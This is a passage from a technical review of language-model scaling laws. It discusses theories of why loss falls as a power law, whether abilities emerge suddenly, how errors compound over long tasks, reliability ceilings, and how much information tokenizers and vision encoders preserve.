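where a, b and c are constants, time measures the progress of training and L₀ is the floor. The width term comes from superposition. The depth term arises because most layers make similar small corrections, and their errors partly cancel, as they do when someone averages many noisy measurements. If layers instead divided the work into distinct steps, Liu argues, the loss could fall much faster with depth.

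The time term comes from softmax, the operation that converts a model's scores for all possible tokens into probabilities. A near-certain prediction requires very large differences between the scores. As the model's error shrinks, so do the corrections it receives, which slows further progress. Liu calculates that loss is proportional to time to the power −1/3, as long as only a few tokens are plausible at each point in the text.

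Liu tested the formula by fitting it to the roughly 200 reconstructed Chinchilla data points with the lowest losses. The fit used the number of tokens instead of training time, because the two are roughly proportional in a single pass over the text. The fitted exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for tokens, and the typical error was 0.4 per cent.

The width result is impressive because the predicted exponent of 1 was derived from geometry. The depth result is too imprecise to confirm an exponent of 1, but it is evidence against 3, the value the theory would give if the layers acted as successive steps of a smooth process. The token exponent, 0.30, is more than three standard errors below one third. Liu attributes the gap to differences between tokens and true training time, and found exponents close to one third in the Pythia models, for which the true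 time was available. But Besiroglu and colleagues found a higher value by fitting a different formula to largely the same data, so the small error bar on 0.30 probably understates the uncertainty.

A model has about 12 × width² × depth parameters, and the best width for a large model is about 70 times the depth. Doubling both width and depth keeps this ratio and multiplies the parameters by 2² × 2, or eight. It also halves the formula's width and depth terms, so **eight times the parameters halve the part of the loss that depends on model size**. This corresponds to an exponent of one third, close to Chinchilla's 0.34.

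Under the original constants, the part of Chinchilla's loss that depends on model size was only about 0.08, so a model eight times larger would lower the loss by about 0.04. The part that depends on training time also halves with eight times as much training. Halving all of the loss above the floor therefore takes 8 × 8, or 64, times the compute. The model's exact shape matters little, since ratios of width to depth from about 30 to 180 increase the part of the loss above the floor by less than 5 per cent. GPT-3's parameter count and 96 layers imply a ratio of about 128, which is within that range.

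Liu finds no sign that the width law is about to end. Across the models in the superposition study, the average overlap between token vectors kept falling as width increased, which suggests that the number of features a model needs is still much larger than its width. Liu also states that the three terms will not plateau above zero at any finite scale, though L₀ would remain. This follows from the formula, since a/width can shrink forever, so the claim is only as reliable as the formula is outside the measured range.

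Liu suggests designs that might remove the depth and time terms as obstacles, but proposes no way to make superposition more efficient. In the most optimistic case, where those designs work, halving the loss above the floor would take 4 times the compute instead of 64. Representation would then determine how fast loss falls with compute, but it would not impose a limit above L₀, as it does in the ceiling argument.

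### Data or architecture

These theories disagree about where the power law comes from. In *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves*, Millidge (2025) argues that it comes mainly from the data. He compares natural data to a fractal, which has more detail at every scale, and says larger models capture finer detail. Any sufficiently expressive architecture should therefore show a power law on such data, although its design affects the coefficients, and a weak design may do worse than a power law. Millidge expects the power law to end on a fixed dataset once the model has memorised all the data's structure, but in theory to continue forever with unlimited new data from the same source.

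Liu accepts this account for linear models trained on squared error, because they learn each direction of the spectrum separately and can hold only a limited number of them. But Liu argues that the exponents of language models, which use superposition and softmax, hardly depend on power laws in the data.

Changing the data while keeping the architecture fixed can test the two views. Transformers trained to predict random walks on graphs show scaling laws even when the correlations in the data contain no power law, so a power law in the data is not strictly required. But the exponents change steadily when the training text comes from progressively simpler imitations of language, which is hard to explain if the architecture alone determines them. The two views are not entirely separate, since Liu's time term also depends on the small number of plausible next tokens in language.

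Millidge's follow-up essay, *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), explains why natural data might have structure at every scale. In a hierarchy such as kingdoms, phyla and species, finer distinctions each come up less often, but there are more of them. If the two effects cancel, every level contributes about the same amount of predictive information, and a model that has learned one level always has another worth learning. Millidge expects scaling to end if developers can no longer give models the capacity and clean learning signal they need, or if the data have no more structure to learn.

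Developers also partly control the order in which a model learns features. In the essay's rough illustration, features of advanced mathematics rank around number one million in ordinary web text, so a model learns them late. Adding mathematical text moves them up the ranking. A skill that appears out of reach on a scaling curve may therefore be so only for that mixture of data. The training objective also affects what a model learns. A model that only had to label parts of speech could succeed while ignoring most of the structure in its text, whereas next-token prediction rewards learning almost anything that improves the prediction.

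### Power laws from random features

The network in Maloney and colleagues' model never learns its features. Each feature is a random mixture of the inputs, passed through a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts only the weights that combine the features into a prediction, yet the loss still falls as a power of the number of features. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) works out how a power law in the data's spectrum carries over into the features despite the random mixing.

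This result supports the argument that a smooth loss curve does not show that a model is learning good representations. The spectrum depends only on how pairs of measurements vary together, so one could in principle generate data with the same spectrum as language but no grammar, facts or reasoning. A large model trained on these data might produce the same smooth curve and predict them very well without learning anything that people would recognise as intelligence.

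The conclusion is sound, because one clear example of a power law without learned features is enough to establish it. But the claim about artificial data also requires that the directions in the spectrum help with the prediction, as they do in Maloney and colleagues' model, where the answers depend on the latent features. A power-law spectrum alone is not sufficient even for a scaling law. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* describes a dataset of tosses from many biased coins, with biases ranging from common to very rare outcomes. The combined data can show a power law, but the only thing to learn about each coin is its bias, so a model soon stops improving.

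The argument also doesn't show that language models have poor representations. Maloney and colleagues warn that their analysis may not apply in the same way to networks that learn their features, as language models do. To judge the quality of those features, researchers have to examine the models' internals, as they did in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*.

The argument undermines the step from "the loss is falling as predicted" to "the model understands its subject better", on which many optimistic readings of scaling laws rely. It also weakens one version of the case for a ceiling. Random features are about as crude as a first representation can be, and training never improves them, yet the loss keeps falling as their number grows, until the data has no more structure to capture. A poor first representation can therefore increase the model size needed to reach a given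 loss without stopping progress. This doesn't affect Premise 3, because scaling a random feature model enlarges its first representation, whereas a tokenizer stays the same as the model grows.

Forecasts of loss, such as OpenAI's for GPT-4, are unaffected, since they need only a regular curve, not good representations. But *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that clear scaling laws exist only for the loss on a fixed distribution of text, as the model and the amount of that text grow.

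## From lower loss to greater capability

Loss is an average over every token in the test text, and any one skill affects only a few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication. If a model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 0.01 to 0.9, it goes from being unable to multiply to usually getting the answer right, but its average loss falls by only 0.00045. With the original Chinchilla constants, 100 times the compute lowers the loss by about 0.13, nearly 300 times as much. The scaling law predicts only this total, not whether any of it comes from better multiplication. Forecasting capability therefore also requires separate evidence of how loss relates to success at a task.

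### Weak and strong scaling

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis, that test loss falls as a power of training compute, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as the loss falls. They argue that only the weak hypothesis is falsifiable, but they also call it "uninteresting" because nobody would care about loss if it had no connection with ability. The strong hypothesis matters more, but under it emergent abilities are unpredictable by definition. When an ability fails to appear, a defender can reply that it, or some other ability, will appear at the next scale.

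The objection is a fair one against the hypothesis as stated, but it doesn't apply to every claim that scaling brings abilities. Researchers can predict that a model will reach a specific score on a given task at a given scale, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend registering such predictions before testing. A failed prediction would count against the theory behind it.

The usual argument that falling loss leads to new abilities is the compression hypothesis. A model cannot predict unfamiliar text from memorised passages, so it has to find regularities that summarise what it has read. On this view, the best summary of text about the world is a working model of the world. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. Some evidence supports this view. Networks trained on moves in the board game Othello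 form an internal representation of the board and use it when choosing moves. But researchers have done little to measure how a model's complexity changes during training, which is what the theory is about. Falling loss alone also does not establish that this kind of compression is happening, as the random-feature networks showed.

A more modest second step is to use loss as an index of ability and measure how the two are related. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models that shared a text collection, tokenizer and architecture but differed in size and amount of training data. Models with the same pretraining loss performed equally well on various tasks. On some tasks, however, ability appeared only once the loss fell below a threshold, and the scores of models above the threshold did not indicate that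 it would. Loss is therefore a usable index within the range already measured, but it is little help in forecasting what a much larger model will do. The relation can also break down completely when the test material differs from the training text, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025).

### The dispute over sudden abilities

For several years, the debate about this second step was mostly about whether abilities appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On many tasks, scores stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose sharply, and they concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted this.

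The best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), attributed the jumps to researchers' choice of metric. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model gets each digit right independently. As its accuracy per digit rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent. A steady improvement looks like a jump if the test gives credit only for perfect answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT models' arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps disappeared. They also produced artificial jumps in image tasks by choosing a suitable metric.

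That reply explained many of the curves, although a model that gets four digits out of five right is still of little use to someone who needs the exact total. It left other curves unexplained. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes, the networks split into two clusters, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly could not. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure based on loss. As networks grew, the proportion of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

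They found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset part of its final layers in 80 different ways and retrained it on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. When the questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, one group of models scored near zero because they could not answer in the required multiple-choice format. The other group scored at least 25 per cent, the level of random guessing. A model three times larger reached that level consistently, so a large part of the apparent "emergence" in this experiment was learning the answer format.

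Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when an ability appears suddenly. They used ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly and at different times in different runs. It appeared earlier on average in larger models, and some of the smallest never acquired it. Baherwani and colleagues then tested the role of attention patterns, which control how strongly a model draws on each earlier token. They copied the patterns of up to 16 attention heads from the first saved version that could do the task into the version saved just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so most of what the task required was already in place in the earlier version.

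The dispute has therefore narrowed. Some jumps disappear under better metrics, while others are real changes in individual models, though the probability of such a change varies smoothly with scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested in October 2026, and Berti and colleagues note that most of the 137 abilities that Wei's group catalogued have not yet been matched to a mechanism inside the model. Neither side's position implies that abilities will keep appearing or that they will stop. Later experiments suggest caution about apparent ceilings, because most scaling studies train one model per size, and a failure at one size may be due to an unlucky random seed. But Zhao and colleagues also found an apparent limit that more width did not remove. None of their single-layer networks could add the longer numbers, even though they were perfect on the lengths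 they had trained on.

### Small errors and long tasks

A limit on loss does not have to be a limit on capability. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the length of task that a model completes half the time:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Loss per step, −ln(p) | Steps completed half the time |
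|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 6,931 |

Once p reaches 0.99, the loss on each step can fall by only another 0.01, but there is no limit to how long a task the model could finish as p rises further. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests made of short questions understate progress, because gains that look negligible on one question multiply the length of work a model can finish. The AI researcher Yann LeCun drew a pessimistic conclusion from similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", because for any fixed p below 1 the chance of finishing a task shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer.

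Both readings are correct, and which one applies depends on whether p stops rising. The floor in the scaling law does not settle this. If the floor consists only of free choices such as "table" or "sofa", it does not limit a calculation in which each step has one right answer. But if the floor includes an error that the design can never remove, and this error spoils one step in 1,000, no model of that design gets past 693 steps. The formula therefore shows that bounded loss does not imply bounded capability, but it does not show that capability is unbounded. Even if capability kept growing, it could require far larger models. If the error per step shrank with model size as the parameter term in the original Chinchilla law does, a tenfold increase in length would take about 870 times as many parameters.

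To test the reasoning, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, however, even the best had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models kept the total correct for considerably more turns, and the gains showed no sign of diminishing, though the study compared at most four sizes in each family.

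Accuracy fell as the task went on, whereas the formula assumes it stays constant. Sinha and colleagues found two causes by rewriting the record of earlier turns. Even when the record contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. That problem almost disappeared in models with over 200 billion parameters. Planting errors in the record lowered accuracy at turn 100 further, and greater model size did not help. A model trained to continue text plausibly seems to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

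The tendency of errors to cause further errors matters less for the formula than it might seem to. If the first mistake ruins the task, only the model's accuracy before any mistake counts, and scale did improve that accuracy. The tendency does harm in tasks where mistakes can be reversed, because a model that has just made one is then less likely to recover.

Correlation between errors can also make the formula too pessimistic. If one run in 100 goes wrong at every step and the other 99 never go wrong, the average accuracy per step is 0.99. The formula gives 69 steps for that accuracy, but 99 per cent of runs would finish a task of any length. Real tasks probably fall between this case and fully independent errors, since some are hard throughout and others easy. Average accuracy per step is therefore a poor guide to how long a task a model can finish, unless someone also measures how the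 errors cluster.

Correcting errors changes the result even more. If a model errs on one step in 100 but a check lets it fix nine out of ten errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and the length rises from 69 steps to 693. The check could be a test suite, as in Li and Shi's programming experiment. Sinha and colleagues did not credit self-correction in their main measure, and found that prompting models to check their own answers did not fully remove the effect of past errors. Their task is also much simpler than real work, although they report the same effect in more realistic tests of AI agents.

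*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) shows that if every step carries some minimum risk of a serious error, the chance of an acceptable output falls at least exponentially with its length. This result assumes that later tokens never correct an earlier mistake. Majumdar then adds a perfect checker that inspects and repairs the text so far, and proves that this never makes the accumulated errors worse. How much the checker helps depends on the task. It can find a missing bracket in a program soon after the mistake, but whether a word suits a poem may depend on lines that haven't been written yet.

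### Ceilings on particular tasks

Researchers can also fit task scores directly to model size or compute, without using loss, but the results are much less regular than loss curves. *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, a 2025 blog post, cites a review by Lourie, Hu and Cho that found reliably predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of 46 tasks. The post also asks whether different observers would agree on which plots count as predictable. A flat or irregular curve for one task is therefore common and is not enough to establish a ceiling.

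*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) reports one of the starkest examples of accuracy staying flat as models grow. Models from the OPT and Pythia families scored 19 to 20 per cent on mathematics questions from MMLU at every size up to 30 billion parameters, while their loss on those questions fell by 31 per cent. Their accuracy on plain arithmetic rose from 2.4 to 31 per cent over the same range of sizes. If the measurements are sound, loss on a task can fall without any improvement in accuracy.

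There are reasons to doubt that these scores show a ceiling. They are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, which suggests a fixed bias in how the models answered, and Zhao's experiments show how much an MMLU score can depend on mastering the format. The test used only 250 questions. For a separate experiment, the same paper reports baseline MMLU scores of 50 and 44 per cent for two of the same OPT models, without explaining why these are higher. Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 on models that were already old, and says the results do not establish a fundamental limit of the architecture.

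Later models of similar or smaller size have scored far higher. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed about 5,000 existing results and tested over 2,000 more models, released between 2022 and 2026, on six benchmarks. They used each model's score after any further training by its developers. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2 per cent of models exceed, rather than the average. At 10²⁴ operations, this boundary was 83 per cent for following instructions, 56 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 54 per cent on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark called MATH.

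On four of the six benchmarks, later models exceeded the boundary fitted to the previous period about as rarely as predicted. The limit on scores at a given amount of compute was therefore stable, though developers can still reach higher scores by using more compute. In mathematics, the boundary itself kept rising, mainly among models trained with the most compute.

A second analysis compared models by size. Among those with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on the mathematics test rose from 3 per cent at the start of the data to 94 per cent at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15 to 52 per cent, and larger models kept a clear advantage. The low early scores in mathematics, which could easily have been blamed on the small number of parameters, were due to insufficient training. Base models score far below the boundary in mathematics but close to it on MMLU-Pro, which suggests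 that post-training drove much of the gain in mathematics while knowledge still depends on scale. Leaked test questions might explain some of the rise. Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign of this when they compared scores on a newer mathematics contest with scores on an older test, but they could not rule out a modest effect.

These fits cannot show whether there is a structural ceiling. Zhang and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve, which flattens at the top whether or not the underlying ability does. They tested old boundaries on new models only at amounts of compute that both periods covered, so the tests don't show whether the boundaries hold at larger amounts. Most of the periods were also only three months long. The study is much better evidence on whether capability is a single quantity that rises with compute. When the researchers reduced the scores on all six benchmarks to a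 few underlying factors, three accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation, and only one of those rose clearly with pretraining compute. The single term "capability" may describe that factor reasonably well and the others badly.

Majumdar's theory, unlike these fits, does derive a ceiling that no amount of scale can lift. The reliability ceiling of a task is

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) is how much of it the prompt removes. Suppose there are eight equally likely outputs, which is three bits of uncertainty, and the prompt narrows them to two. It has removed two of the three bits, so R* is two thirds. This is a fraction of information and should not be read as a success rate, since a model choosing between the last two outputs would be right half the time.

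The proof uses the data-processing inequality, which also supports premise 1 of the ceiling argument. A model cannot supply information about the user's intention that is missing from the prompt. Majumdar divides this missing information into two kinds. The first exists somewhere, such as in a company's code or a patient's test results, and adding it to the prompt raises the ceiling. The second is a matter of taste with no settled answer, so nothing can supply it. The evidence is slight. On most writing benchmarks the best scores cluster well below the maximum, while on mathematics benchmarks where the leading models score about the same, their scores are close to the maximum. Unreliable grading of essays could produce the same pattern.

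Majumdar also counts factual questions among the tasks with missing context, because looking up the facts helps. But if everyone who asks for the capital of France should get the same answer, the question already determines that answer, and R* is 1. A model that gets it wrong has failed to learn something, which more training might fix. The theory's permanent limit therefore applies only where the right answer to the same prompt can vary. For arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programs, R* is 1 and the theorem imposes no ceiling.

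That value of 1 applies to the prompt as the user wrote it. If a model's first stage discards part of the prompt, the achievable reliability can be lower, by an amount that depends on the model's design as well as the task.

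## What the input layer discards

How far reliability falls when a model's first stage discards part of its input depends on what that stage loses. The data-processing inequality covers a chain of three things: a source X, a representation Z computed from X, and an answer Y computed from Z alone. It states that

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z)

where I(X;Z) is the amount of information that Z carries about X. The answer can carry no more than that.

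Suppose an encoder, the network that turns an image into vectors, produces the same vector for a photograph of a clock at three and a photograph of the same clock at four. The two photographs are equally likely, and a later network must use the vector to tell the time. It receives identical input in both cases, so it answers "three" with the same probability, q, in both. It is then right with probability q on the first photograph and at most 1 − q on the second, which averages to at most 50 per cent. Making the later network larger or training it on more data does not raise this limit.

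If the first photograph were three times as common as the second, a network that always answered "three" would be right 75 per cent of the time. It would have learned which answer is more common, but not how to tell the two photographs apart. Overall accuracy also depends on how often such pairs come up. If they make up a tenth of all questions, with both photographs in each pair equally common, a network that answers everything else correctly can reach at most 95 per cent.

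The proof assumes that Z is the only route from the source to the answer. *MIRL* (2026) applies the inequality "by analogy" to models that describe an image before reasoning about it, on the grounds that a detail missing from the description will be missing from the answer. That is reasonable to expect, but it is strictly true only if the model cannot access the image again while it reasons, and attention usually gives it that access. The proof also assumes that the two vectors are identical. If they differ even slightly, a later network could in principle distinguish the photographs, though learning to do so might be very hard.

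### Text survives, but spelling gets harder

Standard tokenizers are reversible, meaning software can recover the exact original text from the token numbers. Tokenization therefore loses nothing in principle, though the text itself leaves out information about the world. A tokenizer that changed all capitals to lower case would lose information, because "Polish" and "polish" would become the same input.

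Tokens hide spelling, and the standard example is counting the letter r in "strawberry". If the tokenizer splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", the three token numbers don't indicate which letters each piece contains. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) includes a short proof that exact counting is still possible. Every letter belongs to exactly one token, so the word's count is the sum of its tokens' counts, here 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. The vocabulary is finite, so a model could store the letter counts of every token and add them up.

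Models have to learn how their tokens are spelled from their training text, and some learn this much better than others. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters spelled 94 per cent of single tokens correctly, while Amber, with 6.7 billion, spelled 59 per cent correctly. Each model spelled tokens from its own vocabulary, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Every model in the study got the first character right more than 94 per cent of the time and became less accurate further into the token.

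Counting seems to be a separate difficulty. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that small open models, including versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, counted letters with close to the 33 per cent accuracy expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly gave the same answer, usually 1, whatever the word. In *CharBench* (2025), a set of character-level tests, accuracy depended much more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the tokenizer split the word. The split should have a strong effect if hidden letters were the main obstacle. Earlier studies disagreed about the role of tokenization, and a weaker correlation does not mean that it plays no part.

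*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the leading models answered the strawberry question correctly when asked directly, but could still fail on misspelled or invented words. Its examples are hand-picked screenshots, so they give no error rate, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained models on that question, so a correct answer is weak evidence of a general skill. Still, these failures don't amount to a structural ceiling, because a model that knows how its tokens are spelled can write the word out one letter at a time, making each letter its own token, and then count.

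### Different inputs, different internal states

A reversible tokenizer would be little help if the layers after it merged different texts. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that they almost never do, even though attention averages many vectors into one and other operations discard the scale of their input. "Injective" means that two different inputs never produce the same result.

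In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between the vectors that the model produces for the prompts' last tokens. This distance is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, which is a very smooth kind of function. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random point has no chance of landing on it, like a line on a sheet of paper. They construct one setting of the parameters that gives the two prompts different vectors, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Since training starts from random parameters, a new model gives the prompts different vectors with probability one. A training step can stretch and bend the space of possible parameters but cannot flatten a solid region of it into a thin set, so this probability is still one after training.

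They also looked for collisions in real models. They compared 100,000 prompts with one another, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. For a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the most similar vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. They then built an algorithm that recovers the text from the vectors in one layer. It tries candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector, then moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2's vectors, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

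The algorithm needs the vectors at every position. Recovering a prompt from the last vector alone is possible in theory, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that, in general, the input has a single correct reconstruction that is difficult to compute.

A model can preserve information without being able to use it. The theorem holds for a model with random parameters, which can do nothing useful before training. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the two most similar prompts in the main test were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. Both distances count as "different", but the proof does not establish that any later computation responds to a difference of 0.001.

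The proof also assumes exact numbers, whereas real computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision, or after rounding the models' internal vectors to 8 bits per number. Rounding to 4 bits produced some collisions, mostly in the deeper layers. Some very long inputs must share the same vector, because a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 2^65,536 possible values, fewer than the number of possible 4,000-token sequences from a vocabulary of 128,000. But most of those sequences are gibberish, and the model keeps a vector for every token, so attention can still use the earlier ones.

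For text, premise 1 of the ceiling argument is true but matters little, because the first representation keeps nearly all the information. Deriving a ceiling from the tokenizer requires arguing that it makes some information permanently too hard to use. One way to test that claim is to change the input layer.

### Experiments that change the input layer

Token numbers omit how tokens are related. "Run" and "running" may be numbers 5,018 and 2,491, and the model has to learn from context that they are related. *TriEmbed* (Huang and Wan, 2025) restores some of this information by making each token's vector the sum of its own component and the components of the shorter tokens it is built on, so "running" shares a component with "run". According to their fitted scaling curves, such a model matched an ordinary 2.8-billion-parameter model with about 70 per cent as many parameters. When Huang and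 Wan shuffled the token numbers so that unrelated tokens shared components, the gain disappeared, which is good evidence that the relations between words caused it.

Those models had under 3 billion parameters, and most trained on only half a billion tokens. The largest should have trained on about 56 billion, by the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The hint about word structure may help less when a model has trained on enough text to learn the structure without it.

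A bigger vocabulary gives more words and phrases their own rows in the embedding table, but the rows for rare ones get little training. Yu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models*, tried vocabularies of up to 2 million tokens. Over 100 million tokens of training text, 98 per cent of the rows in a 32,000-token vocabulary received more than 100 updates, compared with only 7 per cent in a 2-million-token vocabulary. Performance declined once the vocabulary exceeded about a million tokens.

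They got around this by keeping the vocabulary unchanged and adding vectors for frequent phrases of up to five tokens. A second network computes these vectors during training. Afterward, developers can store them in a table, and looking them up takes almost no computation. With a billion stored phrases, a model of 1 billion parameters outperformed an ordinary one of 1.9 billion while using about half the computation to produce each token. A richer input layer can therefore replace some of the network behind it, although training the second network takes extra computation and the table takes up over 7 terabytes.

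The most drastic experiments reduce the information the input layer carries. In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, Bochkov (2026) replaced the learned vectors with each token's ID number in binary. A vocabulary of 65,536 tokens needs 16 binary digits, which Bochkov repeated 64 times to fill a width of 1,024. These inputs stay fixed during training, and tokens with similar codes need not have anything in common. If later layers needed the input vectors to contain meaning they could build on, such a model should do badly.

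The model without learned vectors did about as well as the ordinary one. Its perplexity, another way of expressing the loss, was 2.36 averaged over three training runs of 17 billion tokens, against 2.44 with learned vectors. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs of the same design, and Bochkov claims neither superiority nor equivalence. On several of the benchmarks, all the models scored close to chance, so equal scores there are little evidence of equal ability.

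At a larger scale, the learned vectors did have an advantage. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026), Bochkov trained five models of 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One used learned vectors, and four used variants of the fixed codes. The table compares the learned version with the plain binary codes and the same codes scaled down to a much smaller size. HellaSwag tests picking the most plausible continuation, and LAMBADA tests predicting the last word of a passage.

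| Accuracy, per cent | Learned vectors | Plain codes | Rescaled codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, after 48 billion tokens | 54.2 | 49.5 | 49.9 |
| HellaSwag, after 100 billion tokens | 57.8 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| LAMBADA, after 48 billion tokens | 43.4 | 40.1 | 41.9 |
| LAMBADA, after 100 billion tokens | 47.7 | 42.8 | 44.5 |

The fixed-code models kept improving, so the table does not show a ceiling. But they did not close the gap with the learned version. On LAMBADA, the gap widened with further training, from 3.3 to 5.0 points for the plain codes. There was only one run of each design, and the learned version had about 100 million more parameters. Adding a layer to a fixed-code model made up two thirds of that difference in parameters, but the model still lagged behind.

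The rescaled codes distinguish exactly the same tokens as the plain ones, but changing only their size recovered 1.8 points of the 5.0-point gap on LAMBADA. At least that part of the gap came from how easily the network could learn from its inputs, not from missing information.

Byte-level models do away with the tokenizer and read text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters, so the spelling is directly visible in the input. An English token covers several bytes, so these models have to process many more positions. The *'LM tokenization' directory*, a reading list on Gwern's website, includes byte-level designs from 2021 onwards. One of them, described in *Byte Latent Transformer: Patches Scale Better Than Tokens* (2024), groups bytes into patches. Software can convert tokens to bytes and back without loss, so even if byte-level models clearly performed better, that would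 show that bytes are easier to learn from, not that tokenization had destroyed information.

### Images lose more

An image goes through several lossy steps before a language model receives it. A typical vision-language model, which answers questions about images, first resizes the picture and cuts it into patches. An encoder converts the patches into vectors, and a small projection network translates these into the kind of vector the language model uses for tokens. Resizing alone can remove the detail needed to answer a question. When a photograph 4,000 pixels wide shrinks to 224, about 320 of the original pixels become one, and a number plate 20 pixels high ends up about one pixel high, too small for any later step to read.

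In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of problems in the encoder. They searched for pairs of images that look clearly different to people but receive similar vectors from CLIP, an encoder that many vision-language models used at the time. Those models often failed simple questions about such pairs. The 50 per cent limit did not strictly apply, because the vectors were not identical, but the language model had very little information for telling the images apart.

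*The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) tried to measure what encoders remove by using decoder networks to reconstruct drone photographs of power lines from the vectors inside four models. Two of the models have no separate encoder and pass image patches almost directly to the language model. On a measure of recovered image structure, the encoder-free models scored 0.31 (Gemma 4) and 0.65 (Fuyu), while the two with encoders scored about 0.02 (Qwen3-VL) and 0.10 (InternVL). InternVL's vectors held at least as many numbers per image as those of the encoder-free models, so its low score is not due to a lack of space. A failed reconstruction does not prove that the detail is gone, since a better decoder might recover it. The injectivity proof for text also leaves the question open for vision models.

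The losses matter for answers. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much the projection step loses in each part of an image by trying to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the projected ones. Models tended to struggle with questions about the parts where the loss was high. In one model that *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) examines, training the encoder further alongside the language model reduced the visual information in the encoder's output. The language model improved the representations it received, but on three of six tests they were still worse than the original encoder's.

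Some visual mistakes also arise after the encoder. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) covers cases where researchers altered an image and the model's answer hardly changed. A simple classifier given only the encoder's output could still tell altered images from clean ones 72 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The output therefore contained information about the change that the language model did not use. Detecting a change takes less information than answering a question about it, so some of the relevant detail may also have been missing from the output, and a wrong answer alone does not show which part of the model failed.

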